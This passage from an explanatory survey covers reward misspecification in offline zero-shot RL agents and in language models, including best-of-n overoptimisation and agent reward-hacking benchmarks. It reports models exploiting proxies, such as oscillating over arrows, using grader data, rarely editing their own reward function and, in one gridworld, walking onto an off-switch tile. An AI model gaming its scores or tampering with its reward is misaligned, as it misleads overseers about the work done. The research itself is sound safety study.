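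VC-FB lowers the value directly, so its pessimism does not depend on the sign of the reward. But it does not fully reproduce the survival instinct. A reward of zero everywhere gives z = 0, which makes F(s,a,z)·z zero for every action, recorded or not. VC-FB therefore loses its pessimism when the reward is zero, whereas the agents of Li, Misra and colleagues remained cautious.

### How well the remedies work

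Jeen and colleagues tested their methods on 17 tasks in four simulated environments, using only 100,000 recorded steps from each dataset. Both methods outperformed plain FB overall, and also outperformed an offline algorithm that had trained on each task's reward. In his thesis, *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen reports that the advantage over plain FB grows as the dataset shrinks.

A later comparison is less favourable. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* tested both methods alongside its own, BREEZE, on full datasets and on samples of 100,000 steps. The table gives the average scores for data collected by RND.

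| Robot and data | FB | VC-FB | MC-FB | BREEZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, full | 661 | 653 | 659 | 693 |
| Two-legged walker, 100,000 steps | 264 | 350 | 287 | 525 |
| Four-legged robot, full | 671 | 609 | 684 | 725 |
| Four-legged robot, 100,000 steps | 176 | 233 | 123 | 474 |
| Robot arm, full | 32 | 46 | 41 | 84 |
| Robot arm, 100,000 steps | 7 | 9 | 13 | 36 |

Four exploration algorithms and three robots give twelve comparisons. VC-FB beat FB in nine of them on the small samples but in only two on the full datasets. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between training runs. BREEZE beat FB in all twelve on the full datasets and in eleven on the small samples. These figures come from the best point in each method's training, which a developer could not identify without rewards to test on.

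BREEZE avoids estimating the value of missing actions during this part of training. It learns a state's value from recorded actions alone, with a loss that penalises underestimates 99 times as heavily as overestimates, so the result approaches the value of the best recorded action. Its ideal policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

μ(a|s) exp(α A(s,a)),

where μ is the frequency of the action in the data, A its estimated advantage over the state's value, and α is 0.05. An action that the data never contain has μ = 0, so no reward, however mistaken, can select it. A rare recorded action has no such protection. An advantage of 200 multiplies its probability by about 22,000 relative to an action with no advantage. The method also compares only actions, so small departures can still add up.

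BREEZE's developers tuned it for performance on the supplied reward. In their tests, the score rose almost steadily as the learned value approached the value of the best recorded action. A developer who chooses settings by benchmark score alone will therefore tend to make the agent pursue the supplied reward as strongly as the data allow.

The paper also found that FB and MC-FB often predicted that a policy would spend an enormous amount of time in future states, or a negative amount, which is impossible. These errors would affect a warning system that used F and B to estimate how far a policy strays from the data. BREEZE's predictions fell mostly within a plausible range, but its method for choosing actions takes more computation.

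### Broad data and narrow data

An agent that stays within its data can follow only the policies that the data support. Adding data can expand this set, and if the agent still optimises well, it will do at least as well as before on any correctly written reward. But the added policies can include worse ones, which the agent may follow if its reward is mistaken.

The charging robot, which can go through a wet patch or take a longer dry route, shows both effects. A penalty of 3 for each step in the water matches its owner's wishes. Suppose the developer can choose from three datasets. The first contains only the dry route, the second also contains robots walking straight through the water, and the third adds robots standing in it. The table gives the intended return at γ = 0.9 for an agent that optimises the supplied reward perfectly while staying within its dataset. In the last column, the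 owner has dropped something in the patch and wants the robot to stand there, for a reward of 1 per step.

| Data | Penalty of 3, as intended | Penalty of 1 | Bonus of 3, by mistake | Stand in the patch, as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route only | 4.30 | 4.30 | 4.30 | 0 |
| Also walking through | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.72 | 0.73 |
| Also standing in water | 4.30 | 3.72 | −21.9 | 7.29 |

The robot trained on the narrowest data is safe under all three charging rewards, but it cannot carry out the last request. Training on the broadest data lets it do anything the owner might want, but also lets it carry out requests she makes by mistake. A correctly written charging reward gives the same result with every dataset, so a test with that reward would not reveal the difference.

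The experiments on real datasets fit this pattern. Li, Misra and colleagues found that varied data made agents more sensitive to errors in the reward, and they questioned the common view that more exploration is always better. FB-CPR struggled with movement on the ground, which was very different from most of its training recordings, even when the user's request was reasonable. Jeen and colleagues wanted agents that could work with narrow data because most organisations have such data, but narrow data leave an agent less able to serve unusual requests.

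The amount of data matters less here than which states it contains. A developer could collect many varied examples of useful behaviour and delete the few that lead to serious harm, as in the safety experiment. But deleting them restricts every future user, including one with a good reason to send the robot into the water. Deletion also works only if the agent is cautious about actions missing from the data. A plain FB agent may overestimate the value of the actions the developer removed.

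## What language models do with a scoring rule they were not trained on

People often score language models' answers with rules that played no part in the models' training. A teacher may want essays that do well on her marking scheme, or a company may want the replies that its satisfaction software rates highest. The user can apply the rule to pick among finished answers, or put it in the prompt for the model to aim at. The first method is easier to analyse because the user sets the amount of optimisation with a single number, how many answers to generate.

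### Choosing the best of n answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to one prompt, a reward model (a network that predicts how good an answer is) scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring answer. The language model does not change and does not receive the scores.

If scores are continuous, so that ties never occur, a short calculation shows how far selection departs from the model's ordinary behaviour. Replace each score by its percentile u, the share of the model's own answers that score lower. For a single answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). A single answer has density 1, so n·u^(n−1) is also the factor by which selection multiplies an answer's probability. The KL divergence is the average logarithm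 of this factor over the selected answers, for which ln u averages −1/n:

KL = ln n + (n − 1)·(−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The chi-squared divergence is the average square of the factor over ordinary answers, minus 1:

χ² = ∫ n²·u^(2n−2) du − 1 = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 1.84 and the chi-squared divergence is 7.26. For n = 512, they are 5.24 and 255. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that both formulas remain upper bounds under weaker assumptions that allow ties. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) adds that the KL formula is nearly exact when n is small compared with the number of possible outputs. When n is larger, the formula can overestimate the divergence. With ten equally likely answers, the true KL divergence cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30, however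 many answers the user samples.

Best-of-n selection can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. If a model produces some exploit once in 1,000 answers, the best of 16 will be that exploit at most 1.6 percent of the time, even if the exploit always gets the top score. A forward-backward agent has no such limit, because it pursues the highest effective reward no matter how rarely that reward appears in the data.

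### Why more choice can make answers worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) is an early systematic study of the problem. They trained proxy reward models to predict a "golden" reward that stood in for human preferences. According to Mroueh's summary, the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, while the golden reward deteriorated as optimisation continued, under both best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning.

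Ordinary errors in a score do not produce such a fall. Suppose a score is an answer's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 16 answers has a score of 2.5 and a quality of 1.25. With 512 answers, these rise to 4.3 and 2.15. The score exaggerates the quality, but choosing from more answers still gives the user a better one.

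Sampling more answers and keeping the one with the highest score eventually lowers quality if the very highest scores belong to worse answers. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct and score 1, one in 1,000 is wrong but scores 2, and the rest are wrong and score 0. The highest-scoring of n answers is correct if at least one of them is correct and none scores 2, which has probability 0.999ⁿ − 0.699ⁿ. This probability is 30 percent for one answer, peaks at 98 percent for 16, and then falls to 60 percent for 512 and less than 1 percent for 5,000.

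Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) call the turning point the hacking threshold in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They prove that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, so it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They describe the rise and fall as inevitable in their abstract, but steady improvement is also possible under their theorem.

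The threshold follows from the density above. The derivative of the average true reward with respect to n is the covariance, among winning answers at that n, between true reward and ln u. More samples therefore help as long as higher-scoring winners tend to have higher true reward. At n = 16, half of the winners come from the highest-scoring 4.2 percent of the model's answers. At n = 512, half come from the top 0.14 percent, so a reward model can be accurate on almost everything the model writes and still select bad answers. If scores follow a bell curve, the bound in *Correlated Proxies* guarantees that selecting from 16 answers helps only when the score's correlation with the intended reward is above 0.76, and for 512 answers the correlation must be above 0.98.

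An experiment by Khalaf and colleagues shows how much a proxy's accuracy at the top scores matters. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading only for the top 5 percent of scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With 50 samples, the highest-scoring answer comes from that 5 percent 92 percent of the time. From about 50 samples onwards, a well-tuned, gentler form of selection gave a true reward about 10 percent higher than taking the top score.

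### Measured losses and remedies

A user can limit the damage by optimizing the score less strongly. Soft best-of-n picks one of the sampled answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 every sampled answer is equally likely, and at very high λ the top-scoring answer is nearly always picked. Khalaf and colleagues also propose drawing the number of samples from a Poisson distribution. This method nearly matches the best possible trade-off between proxy reward and KL divergence, and has only one setting to choose.

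Their procedure, HedgeTune, finds the right setting by looking for the value at which the covariance reaches zero. It needs some answers with true reward scores, which could come from a stronger but more expensive judge. A company that uses the same scoring rule every day can do this calibration once, but a user with a new rule for a single task would have to supply the judgements she hoped the rule would spare her. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) also analyse soft best-of-n in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, and stress that selection depends critically on the quality of the proxy.

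The language model's own habits set another limit. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure how well a base model covers a better policy by averaging, over the better policy's answers, its probability for each answer divided by the base model's. This coverage coefficient C equals 1 + χ². A policy that always gives an answer the base model gives one time in 100 has C = 100. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers, then for any selection method there is a case in which it falls short of such a policy by at least

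¼ · √(C ε²).

With C = 100 and ε² = 0.01, the shortfall is 0.25 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. More computation cannot remove it, because an error that is small on average can still be large on rare answers.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. Their alternative accepts or rejects sampled answers so as to impose a chi-squared penalty on the result. With a fixed penalty, drawing more samples does not make its performance worse. Best-of-n may still be a good method when n is well chosen, and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines whether it is suboptimal under different assumptions.

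Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise individual answers instead of the whole distribution. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers. The network predicts poorly for unusual answers, so a large error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable there. They subtract a multiple of the error from the score. The method, which they call caution, resembles a curiosity bonus with the sign reversed.

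They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter model on three sets of reasoning problems with known answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best number of samples, then at 512 samples.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
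| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

On BigBench-Hard, selection by the reward model eventually eliminated nearly all of the language model's accuracy. "Caution alone", which ignores the score and picks the most typical answer, beat the method that combines caution with the score on two of the three sets. Using the score therefore lowered accuracy on those two sets, and adding caution only partly offset the harm. Caution kept most of its benefit on the two sets for which Yu and colleagues had not trained the predictor. But it detects only unusual answers, so it would miss a familiar kind of answer that the reward model overrates.

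### Agents in a text version of old safety tests

When the objective is in the prompt, the model itself does the search, and no formula in n limits how far its behaviour can move. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* tests models as agents in text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine small environments that researchers designed in 2017 for reinforcement learning. Five of them separate an observed reward from a hidden score that measures what the designer wants.

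In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a tile that reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present. In Tomato Watering, the agent can make every plant look watered without watering it. Boat Race rewards an agent for crossing arrows in the right direction, although the designer wants it to complete laps. In Safe Interruptibility, a tile may switch the agent off, and the agent should not resist this. In Sokoban, the agent should avoid pushing a box into a position from which the box cannot be recovered.

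The researchers tested two OpenAI models and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before acting. The table gives the observed reward followed by the hidden score, each averaged over 100 episodes.

| Task | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3 Instruct | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 14.8 / 0.4 | 28.1 / 13.4 | 22.5 / 5.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 10.7 / 3.6 | 13.3 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
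| Boat Race | −19.0 / −14.0 | 9.4 / 12.7 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −46.6 / −45.9 | −33.4 / −17.8 | −8.9 / 30.4 | −1.6 / 41.3 |
| Sokoban | 37.4 / 28.5 | 41.2 / 34.8 | 42.4 / 34.1 | 32.3 / 22.8 |

In Absent Supervisor, every model's observed reward was far higher than its hidden score. The same was true of both OpenAI models in Tomato Watering. These gaps are not clear evidence of exploitation, because the prompts did not explain the objective or the rewards. The researchers gave the models only the grid, their own identity in it and the available actions, to stop them recalling safe behaviour from descriptions of the benchmark. In Absent Supervisor, the models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, so they may not have known that the tile mattered.

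A model can also appear to behave well because it misunderstands its environment. Qwen3 Thinking had the best hidden score in Safe Interruptibility because it mistook the off-switch tile for an object to collect. It walked into the tile and, after the shutdown, concluded that it had picked the object up. In another environment, GPT-5-mini moved into lava because it misjudged its position in the grid. Neither result shows what the model would do if it understood the situation.

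In Boat Race, all four models had a higher hidden score than observed reward, so the totals show no sign of reward hacking. But the recorded movements show that GPT-5-mini went back and forth over one arrow, and continued after describing this as oscillating in its reasoning, while Qwen3 Thinking completed laps. Giving GPT-5-mini more computation per step raised its hidden score from 12.7 to 21.2, still well below Qwen3 Thinking's 48.4.

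Boat Race is also the only task in which the researchers stated the objective. When they told Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. They conclude that ambiguity was not the main problem, because Qwen3 Thinking scored higher without the instruction than Qwen3 Instruct did with it. However, the instruction closed more than half the gap between the two models, so stating the objective seems to help considerably, at least for this model and task.

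### Repeated attempts with feedback

A model can search for strategies more effectively if it sees the result of one attempt before making the next. McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) found in *Honesty to Subterfuge* that four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, could discover ways to game a task by reflecting on earlier attempts. Their developers had trained all four to be helpful, harmless and honest, and the experimenters did not first train them on gameable tasks. Reflection uncovered rare strategies that the models might not have tried on a first attempt.

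The ceiling on best-of-n does not apply here, because feedback changes what the model is likely to try next. Suppose an exploit has a one in 1,000 chance of appearing in a first attempt. Ten independent attempts would find it about 1 percent of the time. If feedback doubled the chance after each failure, ten attempts would find it about 72 percent of the time. The doubling is an assumption, and the effect of feedback could be smaller or could favour honest solutions.

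McKee-Reid and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on the high-scoring outputs it produced through reflection. This may have made the model more inclined to game its tasks, and in very rare cases it edited its own reward function. Training a model on transcripts of its use can therefore make it more likely to repeat exploits it found there.

The more recent *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests agents on longer work, in chains of up to seven dependent tasks. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, and jumped at five. The fifth task is the first that the agent cannot check for itself, because the grader uses data the agent cannot see. Thaman attributes the jump to shortcuts becoming more attractive when an agent cannot tell whether honest work has succeeded. Longer chains also give an agent more chances to find a shortcut, but those chances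 would accumulate steadily, so the sudden jump fits Thaman's explanation better.

### Whether training on rewards raises the tendency

Thaman's benchmark also includes results for two DeepSeek models built from the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, which the company then trained mainly on example answers, exploited the tests in 0.6 percent of cases. The rate was 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company trained directly with reinforcement learning.

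In the benchmark, an agent works in an isolated computer environment with a few ordinary tools on realistic tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up a program or rebuilding a damaged dataset. Every task has an honest solution, but also shortcuts, such as using information meant for the grader, skipping required steps or interfering with the measurement. The instructions do not mention monitoring or integrity. One program checks the results outside the agent's environment, and another applies fixed rules to a log of the agent's actions to flag exploits. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged runs, agreed with the flag in 47 of the first group, and found no exploits in the second.

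The 95 percent confidence intervals, 0.1 to 2.6 percent for V3 and 10.0 to 18.5 percent for R1-Zero, are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The breakdown by task family is less reliable. Each family has ten instances of six steps, so a single exploit would amount to 1.7 percent, yet V3's reported rates for the four families are between 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

Thaman acknowledges that the cause of the difference is harder to establish. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also lacked V3's training on examples of good answers, and that training could itself discourage shortcuts.

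The results for the other eleven models in the benchmark partly fit this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9 percent, while OpenAI's reasoning models, which rely much more on reinforcement learning, had rates of 6.8 to 11.8 percent. Google's two models showed a similar difference. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had rates of zero, although their training also included reinforcement learning. Training on rewards therefore does not by itself produce a high rate. The behavior the rewards encourage and the rest of the model's training probably matter more. All thirteen models date from 2024 or 2025, so their rates are a poor guide to how often current models exploit a scoring rule.

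A low rate of exploitation on easy tasks also gives limited assurance about harder ones. When Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the available shortcuts unchanged, V3's rate rose to 3.9 percent and R1-Zero's to 22.3 percent. R1-Zero's rate went from about 23 times V3's to less than 6 times. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8 percent, an increase too small to be statistically significant on its own. No model's rate fell.

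The gridworld experiments compared the same Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, before and after training on the observed reward. Before training, the models scored near the minimum in every gridworld, without the gap between observed reward and hidden score that appeared later. After training, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models earned about 22 in observed reward in Boat Race but nearly 0 on the hidden score, by going back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, in a run that the researchers stopped before it had fully converged.

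Training clearly created these gaps, but a model that can barely move around a grid has little opportunity to exploit it. Training also improved the largest model's hidden score in Absent Supervisor. That would not count as reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, which requires a result worse than the base policy's. The experiment shows that reward training first made the models competent at the proxy, but it does not isolate a change in their willingness to exploit.

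The researchers tried several ways to make training find the intended behaviour:

- Larger models still settled on the same exploits.
- Crediting individual steps, instead of whole episodes, made no difference.
- A prompt to consider unexplored areas only delayed the exploit.
- Showing the model its last ten steps, instead of two, did not help.
- A small bonus for random variation had no effect on the exploits, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent.

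They attribute the failures to early competence. A model that can already read the grid finds a nearby reward at once, and training strengthens that behaviour before the model has tried the alternative. None of these remedies changed the reward or gave the model any information about the hidden score. Other remedies change the environment. Thaman restricted access to grading material, checked intermediate steps and made the grader stricter, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents' success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

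### Learning about exploits from text

A model can also learn such behaviour without receiving any reward. Thaman describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned a model on many examples of harmless reward hacking. This kind of fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce text and doesn't score its answers. The model then exploited rewards in new settings and, in some cases, behaved harmfully in unrelated ones. In a related experiment, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and the model then behaved badly in response to prompts unrelated to code.

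These results show that text alone can change how a model behaves, but the text consisted of demonstrations. A news report about a program that cheated on its test describes the exploit, and often includes the writer's disapproval, but gives the model no cheating answer to copy. Such a report could make the exploit easier for the model to think of, or teach it that people object to the exploit. The two experiments do not separate these effects.

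Most models' training data includes many published examples of exploits. The gridworld researchers withheld the rules of their tasks because the environments, or descriptions of them, might already be in that data. A model that recognises a well-known test can give the expected safe answer from memory, so familiarity with published exploits may either raise or lower its measured exploit rate.

### A loose comparison with zero-shot agents

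A zero-shot RL agent has never trained on a task that people care about, and its data contain recorded movements without any commentary. By contrast, developers have rewarded most deployed language models for pleasing people and solving problems, so a new scoring rule is unfamiliar only in its details. The models' training text also includes descriptions of exploits. Any tendency to pursue a high score could therefore come from the earlier rewards, from that text, or from the request itself.

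Language models also receive the reward as text, not only as numbers. If the owner of the charging robot types a penalty of 1 for wet floor, a forward-backward agent gets only the number and walks through the water. A language model that reads "penalty for getting wet" could guess that she wants the robot kept dry, and might ask her or choose the dry route even though the wet one scores higher. Inverse reward design tries to make this kind of inference by calculation. The same knowledge of the world could help a different model find a shortcut that no robot controller could represent.

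A pretrained language model with no reward training would be a closer match, but such models make poor agents. The gridworld study used versions already trained to follow instructions, because small models with only pretraining often produced invalid actions. Its "before training" results therefore come from models that had already had some post-training.

Best-of-n selection avoids this difficulty because the model only has to write answers. In tests with trained proxy rewards, Khalaf and colleagues used a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not on rewards or human preferences. With some proxies, the true reward still rose and then fell as the number of samples grew. The model was never given a score, so selection alone produced the exploitation, and a user could have limited it by drawing fewer samples.
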